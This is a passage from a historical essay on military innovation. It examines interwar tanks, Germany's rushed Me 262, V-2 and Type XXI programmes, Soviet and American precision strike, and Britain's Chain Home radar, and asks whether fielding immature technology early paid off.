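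Organisation explains only part of Germany's victory over France. Ng thinks the decision that probably did most to lose France the war was leaving third-rate divisions to defend the Ardennes forest, where the main German attack came. The French had also sent their mobile reserve towards the Netherlands. When French light mechanised divisions met German armour at Hannut and Gembloux in Belgium, they inflicted about as much damage as they suffered. With the same tanks and training but a reserve near Sedan, France might have held out for much longer.

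### British and German armour between the wars

The campaign in France provides little evidence about British armour, which played a small and late part in it. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, an early version of his article on harmful innovation, therefore compares the British and German armies in North Africa from February 1941 to November 1942. British forces usually had more tanks, infantry and artillery than the enemy, and their tanks were at least as good, but the British still lost most of the battles until the summer of 1942.

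Kuo traces the defeats to ideas that the British army took up in the 1920s. The army had to police an enormous empire and keep a commitment to defend the borders of western Europe, with fewer men and less money than before 1914. J. F. C. Fuller, who had served with the tanks in the war, and Basil Liddell Hart, a military writer, proposed to solve this problem with small forces made up almost entirely of tanks, which would race into the enemy's rear and do the work of much larger numbers of infantry and artillery. The idea had obvious appeal after the casualties of the war.

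The army tested the idea in exercises. In 1927 its Experimental Mechanized Force lost a race for a hill to an infantry division that had marched overnight. The next year the same division, with some reinforcements, fought a combined tank and cavalry force to a standstill. In 1934 a larger mobile force lost to ordinary infantry, who used mines and anti-tank guns to block its retreat. Liddell Hart complained that the umpires overrated anti-tank guns, which they represented with flags that were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. The last armoured division Britain designed before the war had only one infantry battalion, but during the war the army settled on four.

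So Britain had useful test results but explained them away. The tests were poor because the army could rarely afford suitable vehicles. Through the early 1930s, a single experimental tank could cost more than the whole year's budget for tank experiments. This gave enthusiasts a plausible excuse each time, since a better-equipped force might have done better.

The Germans had less experience with tanks and trained for years with dummies. Kuo argues that this mattered less than their decision to keep the mixed infantry and artillery tactics they had developed by 1918, to which they added tanks and radios. They dropped more radical plans that did not work, including a guerrilla defence scheme that failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. TheCollector's *Who Were the Armored Pioneers Between the World Wars?* notes that Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank commander, borrowed from Fuller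 and Liddell Hart. But he wanted infantry and aircraft to support his tanks. Germany therefore took only part of its method from Britain.

In the desert, the German commander Erwin Rommel drew British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns. British artillery could have suppressed the guns, but the army had not taught its gunners to work with fast tanks. Results improved in the second half of 1942, when the British went back to methods from 1918. At the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn, massed artillery opened the way for infantry, with tanks in support. Bernard Montgomery, the British commander, had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties. Rommel was also short of fuel, so the change of method doesn't fully explain the improvement.

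If Kuo is right, it is hard to blame the defeats on fielding tanks too early. The fighting of 1916 to 1918 had correctly taught the British army that tanks broke down, that field guns could destroy them and that they needed infantry and artillery close by. The army retained these lessons only as long as it trained on them, and over the next 20 years it convinced itself that they were wrong.

Money and politics between the wars also shaped the British and French armies in ways that Haig's decisions in 1916 could not have settled. British army spending reached its lowest point in 1932, and when the government began to rearm, it put most of the money into ships and aircraft. It ordered a large expansion of tank forces only in March 1939, and according to HistoryNet, war broke out before industry could build most of the tanks. France had cut conscription to one year by 1928.

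## What did Germany gain from jets, rockets and submarines fielded before they were ready?

In 1940 the German army won in France with fairly ordinary tanks and well-practised methods. By 1944 Germany was losing on every front, and its leaders put much of their hope in weapons that no enemy had. That year Germany fielded a jet fighter, a cruise missile and a ballistic missile, and launched a new kind of submarine. Historians often call these "wonder weapons", although Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024) finds no evidence that Nazi propaganda used the phrase.

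### The Me 262 jet fighter

The Messerschmitt 262 was about 100 miles an hour faster than the American P-51 Mustang, according to Pavelec's lecture *The Jet Race and the Second World War*. The 262 first flew on jet power alone in July 1942, and the first unit, with nine aircraft, became operational on 20 July 1944. In *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the historian Alfred Price doubts that a modern programme could easily match that pace.

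The weak point was the engine, the Junkers Jumo 004. Its hottest parts needed steel rich in nickel and chromium, and the Allied blockade had left Germany short of both. Junkers had to use poorer metals, so the turbine blades slowly stretched and the flame tubes buckled. Pre-production engines rarely ran for more than ten hours before mechanics had to replace them, and in the spring of 1944 engines still lasted less than 20 hours. In June engine life reached a nominal 25 hours, which the Luftwaffe accepted as enough to start mass production. The Welland engine in the first British jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, could run for 150 hours between overhauls.

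Junkers knew about these faults, so it would have learned little from more engine tests. The Luftwaffe knew much less about how to use the aircraft in combat. At the end of September 1944 it sent a former test unit, Kommando Nowotny, to north-west Germany with 23 jets. Allied pilots soon found that an Me 262 was easy to catch just after take-off and during landing. Once the pilot throttled back to land, the engines picked up speed too slowly for him to get away. The Allies therefore kept fighters circling over the jet airfields. On 7 October an American pilot, Urban Drew, dived from 15,000 feet and shot down two Me 262s before they reached fighting speed.

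In its first full month, the unit claimed to have shot down 19 Allied aircraft and lost six jets in combat and seven more in accidents. Adolf Galland, who commanded the German fighter force, visited in November and withdrew the unit for more training and aircraft repairs. He concluded that the Luftwaffe had sent the jets into combat too early and in too small numbers.

The Allies had at least a partial counter (*C*) about 11 weeks after the first unit became operational. The first fully trained group of day fighters was not ready until late February 1945, so *R* was about seven months. By those dates, the Me 262 never had a lead as a fighter, although it remained very hard to catch at full speed. The counter required enough Allied fighters to watch German airfields all day, which a weaker enemy would not have had.

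By the end of April 1945 the Luftwaffe had accepted more than 1,200 Me 262s, but front-line units never had more than about 180 at once. Pavelec counts 1,294 built and estimates that accidents and air raids each destroyed about 400, and that no more than 400 reached operational units. On their best day, 31 March 1945, Me 262s flew 58 sorties and shot down about 16 aircraft, less than 1 per cent of the Allied force over Germany. Ten days later, 55 Me 262s took off against more than 2,000 American bombers and escorts, and 27 were lost.

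Older accounts blame Adolf Hitler for this poor showing. Museums Victoria, for example, attributes it partly to his May 1944 order that the jet serve as a bomber, and the National Archives' *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (2014) describes him as obsessed with bombers. Hitler wanted about 50 fast jets to attack Allied troops as they landed in France, which Price considers a sensible use for them. But when he gave the order, the engine was not yet ready for mass production, so he had no fighter units to hold back. Price calculates that the order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. Pavelec says that Messerschmitt largely ignored the order.

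Price also reports that more than 100 fighters were idle for lack of engines when Hitler lifted the order in September. Hush-Kit's *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262* (2022) agrees that bombs did not delay the aircraft but disputes the shortage, because contemporary records appear to show enough engines until about December. Even if Hush-Kit is right, the case for blaming Hitler for the delay remains weak. In January 1945, four months after he lifted the order, the Luftwaffe had received over 500 Me 262s but still had no day-fighter unit ready for combat. Bad weather and American raids kept interrupting the pilots' training. Hitler's preference did affect who got the first jets, since 52 of the 60 or so then in operational units were fighter-bombers. The engine probably caused most of the delay up to the summer of 1944, and training most of it afterwards.

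### The V-2 rocket

Germany gained very little from the V-2, even though the rocket gave it a lead of more than six months. German crews first fired it successfully at Paris and London on 8 September 1944, and the Allies could neither match nor counter it before the war ended. It carried about a ton of explosive and arrived faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down.

The V-2 had limited effect mainly because it was inaccurate. *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (Neufeld, 2020) explains that crews could aim it only at a large urban area, and that many rockets failed in flight or exploded in the countryside. Germany launched about 3,000 of them, killing slightly more than 5,000 people, or fewer than two per rocket. Their warheads held roughly 3,000 tons of explosive in total, while Allied aircraft dropped about 40 times that weight of bombs on V-weapon targets alone.

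That bombing is the best argument that the V-weapons were worth having, because it kept Allied bombers away from other targets. But most of this diversion was caused by the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany began launching at London in June 1944. Neufeld notes that the Allies diverted fewer resources to stopping the V-2 because there was no defence against it in flight.

The V-2 also cost at least ten times as much as the V-1. Within weeks, British gunners learned to shoot down many V-1s, partly thanks to the proximity fuze, which set off a shell near its target. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons* puts the deaths from both weapons at more than 15,000, so the roughly 22,000 V-1s Germany launched probably killed around 10,000 people. For the price of one V-2, Germany could have launched ten V-1s and, on average, killed more than twice as many people, though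 neither weapon had any strategic effect.

Aircraft were a better use of the money too. A V-2 cost about 100,000 marks in January 1944 and half that by March 1945, and it could deliver its ton of explosive only once. Neufeld judges that four-engined bombers were far more effective. Rocket and aircraft production also competed for space in the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in central Germany. In 1944 the managers had to confine rocket assembly to the southern half of the tunnels so that Junkers could build Jumo 004 jet engines in the other half.

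Prisoners from the SS concentration camps built the Mittelwerk and assembled the V-2 rockets there. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (2020), Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoner deaths at this site to the V-2, twice as many as the rocket's strikes killed. Up to 10,000 more prisoners may have died elsewhere in the programme. Many of these deaths resulted directly from the rush to produce rockets. Because of that rush, and because it did not care about the prisoners' lives, the SS housed them in the tunnels while others blasted around them day and night. By the end of the first winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000, ill or dying, to other camps.

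Neufeld concludes that Germany's wonder weapons came too early, not too late. Germany was the only state with a rocket like the V-2, but it would have needed accurate guidance or a nuclear warhead to have a strategic effect, and Germany was close to neither.

### The Type XXI submarine

In May 1943 Germany lost 43 submarines. Its existing boats were slow under water and had to spend most of their time on the surface, where Allied radar and aircraft could find them. The new Type XXI had three times the battery capacity of the larger boats then in service. Its designers expected it to travel under water at 18 knots for an hour and a half, while a typical convoy moved at eight knots or less.

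The first Type XXI submarines would have joined the fleet in 1946 at the earliest if built by the usual methods, according to *Innovation for Its Own Sake* (Jones, 2014). Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, could not wait that long, so he handed control of construction to Albert Speer's armaments ministry. Speer appointed Otto Merker, an engineer who had made cars and fire engines. Merker divided the submarine into eight sections weighing 70 to 130 tons each. Inland steel firms, many of which had never done such precise work, built the sections and sent them by barge to three shipyards for assembly.

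Friedrich Schürer, one of the submarine's designers, suggested building the first boat in the traditional way to gain experience with it. Merker replied that this would take at least 18 months, while his own method would take four. Merker won, and a shipyard launched the first boat on 19 April 1944, the day before Hitler's birthday. It leaked so badly that it needed pontoons to stay afloat, and tugs took it straight to dry dock after the ceremony.

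Some submarine sections arrived misaligned by up to three centimetres, and the yards had to take them apart and rebuild them. Pressure tests revealed welding faults that could have killed a crew. The builders had solved these problems by the autumn, but the boats still had defective engine superchargers, torpedo-loading gear and steering. The yards had produced about 80 boats by the end of 1944, but none was fit for action on delivery. They completed 118 in all, of which two sailed on war patrols, and neither sank anything. The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines* identifies the two as U-2511 and U-3008.

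American naval engineers examined Type XXIs after the war. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's *Former German Submarines* concludes that construction began before the designers had fully worked out the design. The Germans had removed the superchargers, which reduced the engines' power. As far as the engineers could tell, no boat ever reached 18 knots submerged. A companion volume, *Report 2G-21* (1946), calls the hydraulic system "unnecessarily complicated". A trial boat could have exposed faults like these before shipyards built them into dozens more. Jones argues that navies normally improve a class by sending crews' reports from sea back to designers and shipyards, and that mass production from scattered factories made this very difficult.

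Merker's timetable looks less impressive if measured to the first patrol instead of the first launch. He and Schürer were arguing in autumn 1943, so a traditionally built boat would have been finished in about spring 1945, when the first of Merker's boats went on patrol. Poor construction caused only part of the delay. Jones considers Allied bombing the greatest obstacle, and crews also had to train in a Baltic full of mines.

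Jones nevertheless defends the gamble against the historian Adam Tooze, who blames the ministry for rushing a revolutionary design into mass production without extensive testing. Jones argues that a few excellent boats would have changed nothing in the Atlantic, so Germany had to build hundreds quickly if it was going to keep fighting there. He admits that Germany might have done better to give up the Atlantic or settle for occasional raids. He also doubts that hundreds of boats would have been enough. The Type XXI did not solve the U-boats' biggest problem, finding convoys, and the Luftwaffe did not provide the long-range patrol aircraft that could have helped.

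One senior engineer estimated that each submarine took as much armaments-grade steel as 30 tanks, and Jones puts the whole programme's steel at the equivalent of some 5,000 tanks. That figure probably overstates the loss, since Germany would also have needed crews and fuel for the tanks.

### Would more testing have helped?

Britain and the United States developed jets at the same time but were in less of a hurry to use them. The Meteor entered service in July 1944, the same month as the Me 262, but the Royal Air Force at first kept it in Britain to intercept V-1s. The first American jet, the Bell P-59, flew in October 1942 with British engines. The Americans built only 66, mainly to learn about jets, and sent none into combat. Its successor, the Lockheed P-80, was flying by the end of the war but did not fight in it.

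Germany built more than 6,500 jet engines, about nine times as many as Britain and over 22 times as many as the United States, according to Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale*. The historian Hermione Giffard finds that Britain concentrated on design and ended the war with an unrivalled range of engines, while American development work laid the basis for postwar production.

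This comparison reflects more than the difference between testing and haste. The Allies could be patient because their piston-engined fighters were already winning. Some of the British delay was also unintended. Frank Whittle, who had invented the British jet engine, thought the companies the government had brought in were ruining his design and refused to work with them.

Germany was already at war, so *p* in the earlier formula was one, and a perfect jet in 1946 would have been useless. Another year of trials would not have supplied chromium or experienced pilots either. Walther Hagenah, who converted to the Me 262 early in 1945, recalled that his ground school lasted one afternoon and that some pilots in his unit had only about 100 hours of total flying time. Many piston-engined fighters could not take off for lack of fuel. Jets burned a fuel closer to diesel. Pavelec says Germany still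 had plenty of it, but Allied aircraft had wrecked the trains that should have carried it.

The rush to build jets made some economic sense. Giffard argues that Germany used jet engines largely as a cheaper replacement for piston engines. An engine life of 25 hours is less of a drawback in an aircraft that the enemy will probably destroy before then. Perhaps the mistake was expecting such an aircraft to change the course of the war.

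Pavelec doubts that having the Me 262 a year earlier would have changed the outcome, and Neufeld thinks Germany had lost by the end of 1941, when it was fighting the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States together. If they are right, Germany would have lost with or without more testing. Its experience is good evidence that new weapons cannot make up for a lack of fuel, metals and trained crews, but much weaker evidence of what an early lead would be worth to a state that has all three.

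### Who gained after 1945?

The victors took German weapons, documents and engineers home. According to HistoryNet, more than 100 rocket specialists went to the United States and a similar number to the Soviet Union. It concludes that the V-2 gave the Allies a technological edge. The Americans fired captured V-2s for research until 1952. The Soviet Union built its own copy, the R-1, but made little use of the German specialists after 1947. Both countries later developed far more accurate missiles and put nuclear warheads on them.

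American engineers at Portsmouth criticized the Type XXI submarine but recommended exploiting its possibilities to the maximum. The British, French, Soviet and West German navies all operated captured or salvaged boats. Other German technology was less useful than its reputation suggested. Douglas O'Reagan found that the Americans were disappointed with much of what they took, according to Warrior Maven's *Did Nazi Germany's Technology Turn America into a Military Superpower*.

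The victors had years of peace to finish what Germany had started, and they could get the materials it had lacked. They gained more from Germany's research than from its rush to mass production, although that rush left them plenty of rockets and submarines to study.

The Soviet Union benefited from both Germany's rushed jet programme and Britain's slower one. Pavelec says the Soviets had no jet programme of their own during the war and based their first jet fighters almost directly on German technology. In the late 1940s Britain sold them a better engine, the Rolls-Royce Nene, which Soviet engineers copied and put into the MiG-15. The fighter also had swept wings of a kind that German researchers had studied during the war. By the end of 1950 MiG-15s were fighting American jets over Korea.

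## Why did the United States, not the Soviet Union, gain from precision strike?

In September 1943, German bombers sank the Italian battleship Roma with two Fritz X bombs, which their crews steered by radio. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, counts the attack among the first combat successes of guided munitions, which are weapons that can correct their course on the way to the target. Guided munitions barely affected the outcome of the Second World War, but in 1991 the United States used much better ones to help defeat Iraq in six weeks. Soviet officers had worked out before the Americans how such weapons would change warfare, but the Soviet Union never built a comparable force, and it broke up at the end of 1991.

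### The Soviet theory

A guided bomb needs its target's current location. However accurate it is, it will miss a column of tanks that has driven ten miles since someone spotted it. Soviet officers therefore wrote about a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that linked wide-area sensors, a largely automated command system, and accurate long-range weapons. A radar aircraft might find the tanks, a command post would pass their position to a missile battery, and the missiles would arrive within minutes. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013), Soviet writers expected each shot to have a 60 to 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and expected such systems to reach ten times deeper behind the front than had been possible in the Second World War.

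Precision strike threatened Soviet plans for a war in Europe. The Soviet army meant to attack in waves, with the later ones driving through gaps the first had opened. From the mid-1970s the Americans and their NATO allies looked for ways to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. The Israeli scholar Dima Adamsky, in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, finds that Soviet theorists had started discussing the new electronics before these Western plans took shape. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, promoted officers known for writing on the subject. Soviet theorists called the change a "military-technical revolution", the third of the century after mechanisation and nuclear weapons. By 1984 Ogarkov was predicting that conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive and begin to rival weapons of mass destruction.

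Ogarkov's staff also wrote a classified five-volume guide to operations, and from 1980 he ran war games and large exercises to test the theory. In 1983 and 1984 troops practised using reconnaissance-strike complexes and defending against them. General Varennikov, who headed the operations directorate, thought the exercises confirmed the theory's basic assumptions, but he was not a neutral judge.

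The Soviet Union got the new weapons more slowly than the United States. The theorists had assumed that both sides would receive them at about the same rate, so the advantage would go to whichever applied the concept faster and more widely. The CIA reported that Moscow was worried about falling behind NATO in the technologies that precision weapons need and was trying to get microelectronics and computers from abroad, legally or illegally. Ogarkov himself wrote in the mid-1980s that the new weapons were not yet available in sufficient quantities. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces managed to link reconnaissance, command and firepower only in a few small operations.

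Politics also held back the Soviet Union. Ogarkov had opposed the invasion of Afghanistan and quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and he lost his post in September 1984. Adamsky argues that Brezhnev-era leaders could have ordered industry to change direction but did not want to. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the economy was collapsing and the government wanted to cut military spending.

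### Why the Americans built first and theorised later

The Americans worked in the opposite order. Adamsky's companion chapter, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, attributes this to strategic culture, the habits of thought that a country's soldiers and officials bring to war. American planners approached security as engineers. They developed weapons to solve a specific problem, too many Soviet tanks, and asked what each weapon would cost and when it would be ready. Soviet theorists tended to assume that whole families of new weapons would arrive eventually, and asked what war would then look like.

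The Americans had plenty of access to the Soviet theory. The CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts could describe the reconnaissance-strike complex in detail, but they still predicted that no foreseeable combination of new technologies would revolutionise warfare. The main exception was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon think tank of about a dozen people. He asked Krepinevich, then on his staff, to find out whether the Soviets were right. In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), first circulated inside the government in 1992, Krepinevich concluded that they were, but warned that new technology would not be enough without new ways of fighting and new organisations.

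Adamsky's account explains well why the Soviets began with theory and the Americans with weapons, but it may give the Americans too little credit for theory. The historian Azar Gat points out that the US Army and NATO were developing their own ideas for striking deep behind the front at about the same time. Adamsky accepts this, but replies that most American officers saw precision weapons as a way to do their existing job better. There is also a less cultural explanation for the Soviet head start. The Soviet Union had the most to lose from weapons that destroy tanks, and thousands of officers in its academies and General Staff whose job was to think about future war. Culture also does little to explain why the Soviets didn't put their theory into practice, which Adamsky himself explains by politics and money.

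### Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam

The American hardware began with a fairly quick and cheap programme. In 1965 the Air Force hired two companies to build competing laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target. Autonetics had better results at first, but Texas Instruments had a cheaper design, which allowed eight test drops instead of four. Texas Instruments improved its bomb's accuracy over those drops and won the contract.

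The United States sent laser-guided bombs to Vietnam for a combat trial in May 1968. More than half of the first 76 hit their targets directly. When F-105 pilots dived on defended targets in North Vietnam with ordinary bombs, half the bombs landed more than 500 feet away. About 15 per cent of the laser-guided bombs dropped in 1969 failed to guide, half the rate engineers had predicted.

The new bombs had serious limits. They needed clear air, and at first a second aircraft had to circle the target to keep the laser on it, within easy range of enemy guns. But they could do damage that ordinary bombs could not. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge and lost 11 planes, but never closed it for long. On 13 May 1972, 14 aircraft attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and some ordinary ones, and knocked one of its two spans off its support.

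The Air Force then largely neglected the weapon for nearly 20 years. General John Vogt had relied on laser-guided bombs as the air commander in Vietnam in 1972, but three years later, as the commander in Europe, he said that lasers "simply aren't the answer" in a place with so much cloud and darkness. Watts adds a more self-interested reason, that fighter pilots owed much of their standing to their skill at dropping ordinary bombs.

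Unrealistic tests also encouraged the neglect. The F-16 fighter had a computer that made ordinary bombs very accurate in peacetime competitions, and many officers concluded that they hardly needed guided ones. But the competitors released bombs at low altitude, while pilots over Iraq in 1991 often stayed at about 18,000 feet to avoid guns and small missiles. Watts calculates that an aiming error that causes a 25-foot miss from 3,500 feet causes a miss of more than 127 feet from 18,000 feet.

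### Assault Breaker and the stealth fighter

In the late 1970s the Americans began testing something close to a reconnaissance-strike complex, in a programme called Assault Breaker. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had alarmed American planners, because both sides lost tanks and used up ammunition far faster than NATO could have sustained in Europe. In 1978 the research agency DARPA began combining an airborne radar, a long-range missile and bomblets that could find tanks by their heat. By the end of 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the parts could work together. The targets were stationary, as Watts notes, while a real Soviet tank column would have been moving and shooting back.

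Assault Breaker never entered service as a complete system, but it may still have helped the United States. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* reports that Ogarkov responded by recommending a "strategic pause" in Soviet weapons purchases, because the Americans seemed to be cancelling out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Soviet analysts greatly overestimated the American military. In his foreword to Krepinevich's study, Marshall recalled noticing their anxiety and thinking it worth investing more to increase it. A demonstration can therefore worry a rival before any unit has the weapon. It is less clear that the worry changed Soviet weapons production.

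The F-117 stealth fighter's shape and coating made it very hard for radar to detect. It first flew in June 1981, and its first unit became operational in October 1983. Its pilots trained at night from a remote base in Nevada for the next five years, until the government disclosed the aircraft in November 1988. Crews therefore had more than seven years to learn to use it before the war with Iraq, while other countries had little chance to study it. On the first night of that war, an F-117 hit Baghdad's telephone exchange with a single laser-guided bomb. The aircraft was new to Iraq but quite mature in the sense used here, because its pilots knew what it could do.

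### JSTARS goes to war unfinished

JSTARS is the best example in this history of a system that proved useful before it was ready. It was a converted Boeing 707 airliner whose radar, developed from the one in Assault Breaker, could track vehicles over a wide area. In December 1990, the only two prototypes were in the middle of development testing when the order came to send them to the Gulf. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* describes the three-week rush to give both aircraft the same equipment and software. No trained operators were available, so the programme had to find and train 70 soldiers and airmen to work alongside staff from Grumman, the manufacturer.

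The two JSTARS aircraft flew to Riyadh on 12 January 1991, five days before the air war began (Stewart, *JSTARS Arrives in Saudi Arabia*). Their first mission started as an engineering test flight and became eight hours of intelligence gathering. According to the U.S. Army's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm*, users developed their methods "on the fly". They had planned to use the radar only for targeting but soon used it to follow Iraqi units as well. The two aircraft flew 49 missions in a row without a failure. The Army used JSTARS with about 32 long-range missiles.

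Sending JSTARS early was probably the right decision. The war had already come, so *p* was one, and a finished version was years away. If the radar had failed, commanders would still have had their existing reconnaissance. The Air Force retired nothing to make room for JSTARS, so this was not the kind of gamble Kuo warns about.

But Ronald Fogleman, an Air Force general, later called the 1991 deployment of JSTARS "very disruptive" to testing and development, according to Aviation Week's *Less Disruptive*. The system's success may also have made it harder to take later test results seriously. In 1996, after the prototypes had also served in Bosnia, the Pentagon approved production of 19 aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E acknowledged the system's usefulness in both operations but warned that it had yet to demonstrate many of its required capabilities. In *Tactical Intelligence* (1997),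 GAO judged the decision on full-rate production premature. JSTARS became officially operational that year, six years after its first use in war.

### From 9 per cent to 60

Guided weapons made up about 9 per cent of the munitions the Americans used against Iraq in 1991. Air Force Magazine (2000) attributes 75 per cent of the damage to laser-guided bombs alone, which were 4.3 per cent of the total. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of Krepinevich's book, puts the figure for all precision weapons at 85 per cent. These figures probably overstate the guided weapons' share of the damage somewhat, since a collapsed bridge is easier to count than the effect of ordinary bombs on troops in trenches, but even a much lower figure would be remarkable for such a small share of the munitions.

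The Americans had excellent weapons in 1991 but not yet a working reconnaissance-strike complex. Most of the targets were buildings, bridges and dug-in forces that planners could find in advance. Watts notes that F-117 crews used essentially the same targeting process as Second World War bomber crews. The results against targets that moved were poor. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 100 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but researchers could not confirm any of these claims after the war.

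In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, roughly 30 per cent of the weapons used were guided. The JDAM was first used in that war. It is a bomb that steers by satellite signals and so, unlike Vogt's bombs, works through cloud. Only the B-2 bomber could carry it at the time, and the Air Force soon used up its stock. By 2001 nearly all American combat aircraft could use it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the guided share reached about 60 per cent.

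The links between sensors and weapons improved just as much. In 1991, about 20 per cent of sorties received or changed their targets after take-off. In 2003, according to early data, more than 90 per cent received updated target information. In one attack on Iraqi leaders in Baghdad that April, bombs landed 12 minutes after the decision to strike. This was close to what Ogarkov's officers had described about 20 years earlier. *R*, measured from the first combat trial of laser-guided bombs, was 23 years if the force of 1991 counts as usable, and 35 years if only the complete system of 2003 does.

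### How long the lead lasted

The American lead lasted far longer than any in the earlier cases. In 2013, 22 years after the first war with Iraq, Watts still considered long-range precision strike a virtual American monopoly. By 2024 Overy judged the lead over China and Russia "slender at best". Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, go further, calling guided weapons and data networks a baseline part of every armed force. That description is fair for short-range guided weapons, but very few states can find and hit a moving target on the other side of the world.

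Horowitz's theory explains much of this. A complete system needs satellites, radar aircraft, secure communications and people who can run them all together, so it is expensive and hard to organise. Watts notes that after the Cold War other countries could not afford even the yearly cost of maintaining the navigation satellites. The United States was also lucky that the Soviet Union had disappeared and China was still too poor to compete. The American lead shrank once China and Russia invested heavily in their own systems. Krepinevich also blames the years that American forces spent on counterterrorism, which left them less prepared for a powerful enemy.

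Weaker opponents found a way to counter precision strike much sooner. Within months of the 2003 invasion, Iraqi insurgents were using ambushes and bombs and fighting from cities, where seeing and striking from a distance was of limited use. So *C* was months in an occupation, but decades for armies that met the Americans in the open. Watts thinks the American advantage also gave countries such as Iran and North Korea a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons.

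The Soviet Union had the idea of precision strike first but gained almost nothing from it, because the Americans could read the theory in translation while Soviet factories could not easily reproduce American electronics. Fielding parts of the system early helped the Americans break a bridge in 1972 and observe the Iraqi army in 1991. But their lasting lead came from making the parts work together, which they did without much urgency. They kept that lead despite neglecting laser-guided bombs for nearly two decades because the Soviet Union could not catch up. Against a rival with equally good electronics, they might have lost it through the same delay, no matter how early they had dropped the first bombs.

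## When has fielding rough technology early paid off?

The American lead in precision strike owed little to haste, but a few other leads depended on it. British tanks in 1917 and 1918 and JSTARS radar aircraft in 1991 were unfinished but still helped armies already at war. Britain's radar chain is stronger evidence for fielding technology early. The government ordered it in peacetime, before anyone had built a complete station, and it was working when the German air force attacked in 1940.

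### Chain Home and the "third best"

On 26 February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, showed that a receiver on the ground could detect a bomber by the BBC radio signal it reflected. That December the government approved £60,000 for five coastal stations. Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, points out that the government committed itself while the research was still under way. The network, later called Chain Home, eventually cost about £10 million.

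Watson-Watt thought the armed forces should accept the third-best design because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes" (quoted in Glueckstein, 2022). Chain Home was third best in several ways. Its aerials hung from towers up to 350 feet high and could not turn. The first version missed aircraft below about 1,000 feet, and operators needed complex calculations to work out a target's position from the display. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* adds that operators sometimes misjudged a raid's height and size, and that the stations faced out to sea, so human observers had to follow raiders once they crossed the coast.

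Germany had better radar sets than Britain, but only eight of its Freyas were working when the war began. Engineering News (2016) describes the Freya as smaller, sharper and easier to move than Chain Home, and contrasts its makers' pursuit of the "best" with Watson-Watt's "good enough". Gregory Clark, an American officer, calls Chain Home "a dead end technology with serious shortcomings" in a paper whose abstract appears in RealClearHistory's *WW II* (2021), but he credits the British with joining it skilfully to an innovative command system.

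The Battle of Britain bore out Watson-Watt's rule. A better type of radar let a controller watch fighters and bombers together on a map-like screen, but an air force that had waited for it would have fought most of the battle without radar. The first operational set of this type went on watch on 18 October 1940, according to DeGering's *Radar Contact*, less than two weeks before the battle's official end.

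Watson-Watt applied this rule to design, but not to testing. In June 1936 he complained to Winston Churchill that the air force had never tried its existing direction-finding organisation in anything like war conditions, and had tested its sound detectors only in artificially simple conditions.

In August 1936, before it had any radar to practise with, the Royal Air Force (RAF) began trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London, to learn how a ground controller could steer fighters to bombers. Henry Tizard, the scientist who had proposed the trials, suggested a simple method. The controller imagined a line between the fighters and the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle to the line. The two courses formed the equal sides of a triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed would meet at its tip.

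Fighters intercepted bombers that flew straight on 26 of 28 runs. They did less well when the bombers turned, because the controller had to start again. During one trial the station commander saw that a course was wrong and corrected it by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the work by instinct. By April 1937 they could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course, and they did so in 17 of 20 experiments. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, notes that no radar had been available for the trials up to then. She is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, who organised the trials for the Air Ministry, but the figures support her high opinion of their value.

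The radar's first exercise, in September 1936, was a disaster, with only one transmitter tower standing. The next series, in April 1937, succeeded, and operators routinely followed aircraft out to 80 miles. That August the RAF tried a "filter room", where staff compared reports from several stations and removed duplicates before passing them on. Further exercises followed in the summers of 1938 and 1939.

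These exercises still missed a serious fault. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, a device that blocked echoes from behind the Canewdon radar station failed. Fighters taking off inland looked like Germans coming in from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters to meet them, and these also looked German, until 116 aircraft were airborne. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots. Black (2020), in *The Battle of Barking Creek*, reports that it took a week to find the fault, which someone was supposed to have fixed earlier that year. The RAF then had ten months to improve its training and equipment before the Battle of Britain.

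Radar was also added to an existing organisation. Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain* shows that the RAF had been developing its air defences since the early 1920s, so there was little argument in the 1930s about what a command system should look like. Practice still affected how well each part worked. On 15 August 1940, operators in the north, who had less experience than those in the south, estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft, but the fighters sent to meet it found well over 100.

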